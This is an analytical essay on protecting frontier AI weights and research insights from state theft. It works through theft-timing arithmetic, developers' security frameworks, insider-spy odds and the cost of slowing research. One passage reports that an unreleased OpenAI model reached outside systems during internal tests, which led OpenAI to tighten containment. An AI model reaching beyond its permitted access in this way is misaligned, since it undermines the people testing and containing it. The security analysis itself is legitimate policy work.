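A top-priority operation to steal a closed model can cost more than the hundreds of millions of dollars its developer spends on it. Few governments would pay that much for a model that loses its edge in six months, although a country short of chips might, because it can't easily build its own. If stolen models age this quickly, security level 3 or 4 is enough for most of them. But an automated researcher could be worth a billion-dollar operation to more than one government, and level 4 would not keep those governments out.

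### Take a model now or wait for a better one

In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence agencies think in mid-2026 that they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company would notice and tighten its security. They must choose between taking Agent-1 immediately and waiting for a stronger model, by which time OpenBrain's security may be too strong to breach.

The scenario's multipliers, 1.5 for Agent-1 and 3 for Agent-2, allow a rough comparison. Suppose that without a theft, the thief's own models give him no speed-up in mid-2026 but catch up with Agent-1 by February 2027, giving him a multiplier of 1.5. He starts six months behind in both cases. The table shows what he has gained six months after the theft.

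| | Steal Agent-1 in mid-2026 | Steal Agent-2 in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier with the stolen model | 1.5 | 3 |
| Multiplier without it | 1 | 1.5 |
| Extra research in six months (months of ordinary research) | 3 | 9 |
| Developer's research that he can skip by building on the copy | 9 | 12 |
| Total gain | 12 | 21 |

If the thief gets the full gain, waiting is better as long as his chance of success in February is more than 57% of his chance in mid-2026. A state with a 60% chance in mid-2026 should therefore wait if it expects at least a 34% chance in February. If the thief can use the model for research but can't build on it, the later theft is worth three times as much as the earlier one, and a 20% chance in February would be enough.

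The table somewhat overstates the case for waiting. A thief who takes Agent-1 early would have better research models of his own by February, which would speed up everything he did afterwards. The table also leaves out the risk of waiting without knowing when the developer will upgrade. In the scenario, Russia waits too long, and its spies have not got into the right places.

A developer that reaches level 5 before it finishes its strongest research model cuts the chance of a successful two-month theft attempt to 5% or less. A thief who expects this will strike early and get a less useful model. But if the developer announces the date of its upgrade, the thief will know how long they have to act.

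By this reasoning, the absence of theft so far is weaker evidence that the weights are secure. A state with access to a developer's systems might have left the weights alone in 2026 because its research would go only about 1.3 times as fast with a stolen model as with a free one. If it believes the forecasts of automated research in 2027 or 2028, it has a reason to wait until then to steal a model.

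### What developers promise for models that do research

Google DeepMind sets two thresholds for this ability in the April 2026 version of its framework. A model reaches the lower one once it has helped to speed up AI progress substantially beyond the historical rate. It reaches the higher one when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. The company recommends level 3 for models at the lower threshold and level 4 for models at the higher one.

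The company expects the speed-up at the lower threshold to come from models combined with its own workflows, so it thinks the weights alone would be worth less to a thief and would not justify very costly security. This fits the estimate that a well-equipped thief would keep about two thirds of the developer's gain. At the higher threshold, the company thinks anyone with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous abilities, which might be catastrophic.

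Yet level 4 is meant to stop the ordinary operations of intelligence agencies, so Google DeepMind's strictest recommendation would not reliably stop the thief Aschenbrenner fears, a state that makes stealing an automated researcher its top priority. Models also cross the lower threshold only after research has sped up, although the company uses earlier warning signs to prepare. If Anthropic's research pace really has doubled, its models would probably have crossed Google's lower threshold by late 2026.

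As with misuse, Google DeepMind can accept weaker security if other developers protect similar models no better. It says its recommendations will have little social value unless the whole field follows them. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk against their competitors, they can all lower their standards together. They scored twelve developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%.

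Anthropic once promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy in February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some commitments, including security on RAND's scale, make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap.

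OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, tracks self-improvement as a category of risk. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024, and the "Critical" threshold if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI requires security controls at High. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities, the case in which a theft would matter most. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

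Asking all developers to tighten security together makes some sense. Suppose three developers have equally good models and a state has a 50% chance of stealing from each. The state has an 88% chance of getting at least one model. If one developer cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance falls only to 76%, but if all three do, it falls to 14%.

The argument fails if one developer automates research months before the others. A thief can't get a model that capable from a competitor with weaker security, so the leader's own defences determine whether a thief can get it at all. The leader also has the most to lose by waiting for its rivals to agree.

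### Insights or weights first?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argued that insights needed the strongest protection years before weights did, because developers were already working in 2024 on the methods behind future automated researchers. The weights had to be secure by the time AI could do the research, he thought, but developers had to start securing them at once because that would take years. He predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

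He also estimated that stolen methods would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. That depends on how far behind China would otherwise be. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months, a tenfold saving corresponds to more than two years of progress, while a lag of six or seven months corresponds to less than a twofold saving. His estimate could still be right for a China that had learned nothing from American companies, but nobody can observe that case.

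Insights are also much harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that some of the most valuable are the easiest to pass on. Experts at their workshop thought an idea as important as the Transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

Dean estimates that the most useful tenth of a month's insights takes up about one kilobyte, roughly half a page of text, whereas the weights take up about two terabytes. By these figures the weights are about two billion times larger, not about a million times, as Dean says. A developer can make stealing the weights slow or conspicuous by limiting how fast data leaves a data centre, but this doesn't stop an employee from remembering half a page of insights.

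The number of people who know an insight therefore matters more than the computers that hold it. Dean expects about 2,000 employees of a leading company to have broad access to recent insights through 2026. He starts from a rate of 0.5%, based on the Manhattan Project, and assumes that at most 1% of these employees work for a foreign state. At 1%, 2,000 people would include about 20 spies, and the chance of at least one spy would be 87% among 200 people and 33% among 40. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and he cites trading firms as evidence that companies can keep such secrets.

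Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights, alongside the five for weights. The first two are ordinary good practice, and the third adds measures such as insider-threat programmes and divided networks. They consider the first three levels achievable now. Levels 4 and 5 could require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and conversations.

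They don't endorse Aschenbrenner's order. In their example, a company protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. But a company that wants strong protection for its insights must also secure its weights, because the weights reveal some of the methods.

Which secrets to protect most, and from when, may depend largely on cost. Basic protection for insights is cheap enough to start at once, even though the insights would still leak. Expensive measures make more sense for the weights, which they can protect, and a company can use them for the few models that matter most for research.

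### What security costs the leader

Critics of strict security say it would slow American developers too much. Aschenbrenner replies that moving at 90% of full speed and keeping the lead is better than moving at full speed and losing the whole lead because China steals everything immediately. The choice is rarely that stark, since a theft usually leaves the leader with some advantage and a developer with mediocre security may still escape theft.

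Security measures that slow research by 10% are worthwhile only if they prevent enough thefts. In the earlier example, where the leader's multiplier is 3, the leader loses 3.6 months of ordinary research a year to the slowdown and 12 to 18 months to a theft. The measures must therefore lower the chance of a theft that year by 20 to 30 percentage points. With the multipliers estimated for late 2026, they would have to lower it by 21 to 48 points, because a theft would do less harm. The case for accepting the slowdown becomes stronger as research automation approaches.

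Each company has a weaker incentive to protect secrets than the country does. A 10% slowdown sets a company back about five weeks a year, and a leading model typically stays in first place for only seven weeks. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which any company that acts alone loses, although the country would gain if all of them acted.

He also argues that companies will lose less by tightening security gradually than by doing it all in an emergency. OpenAI made some emergency changes in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models reached outside systems during internal tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company restricted network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was trying to contain its own models, but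 many of the same controls would hinder a thief.

### How much time is left

Dean estimated that in December 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 and Google might have been at level 3. The 2026 assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic no higher than level 3, and Anthropic's own risk report supports this, so they have gained at most about one level in two years. Dean's estimate that a developer could go from level 3 to level 5 in about a year assumes that the government makes it a top priority.

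Companies probably can't provide this protection alone. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what would do most for AI security. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important measure, but it was not among their ten most cost-effective. Some people involved in the study work for companies that sell AI security services, so they have an interest in more security spending, though less obviously in deterrence.

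If AI could automate research by the end of 2027, a developer that needs a year to reach level 5 would have to start by the end of 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need the highest levels to plan now for whatever takes longest, such as secure buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers. A company that starts too late would face the choice Aschenbrenner described between pressing ahead with a model it cannot protect and stopping until its security catches up, at the risk of losing the lead.
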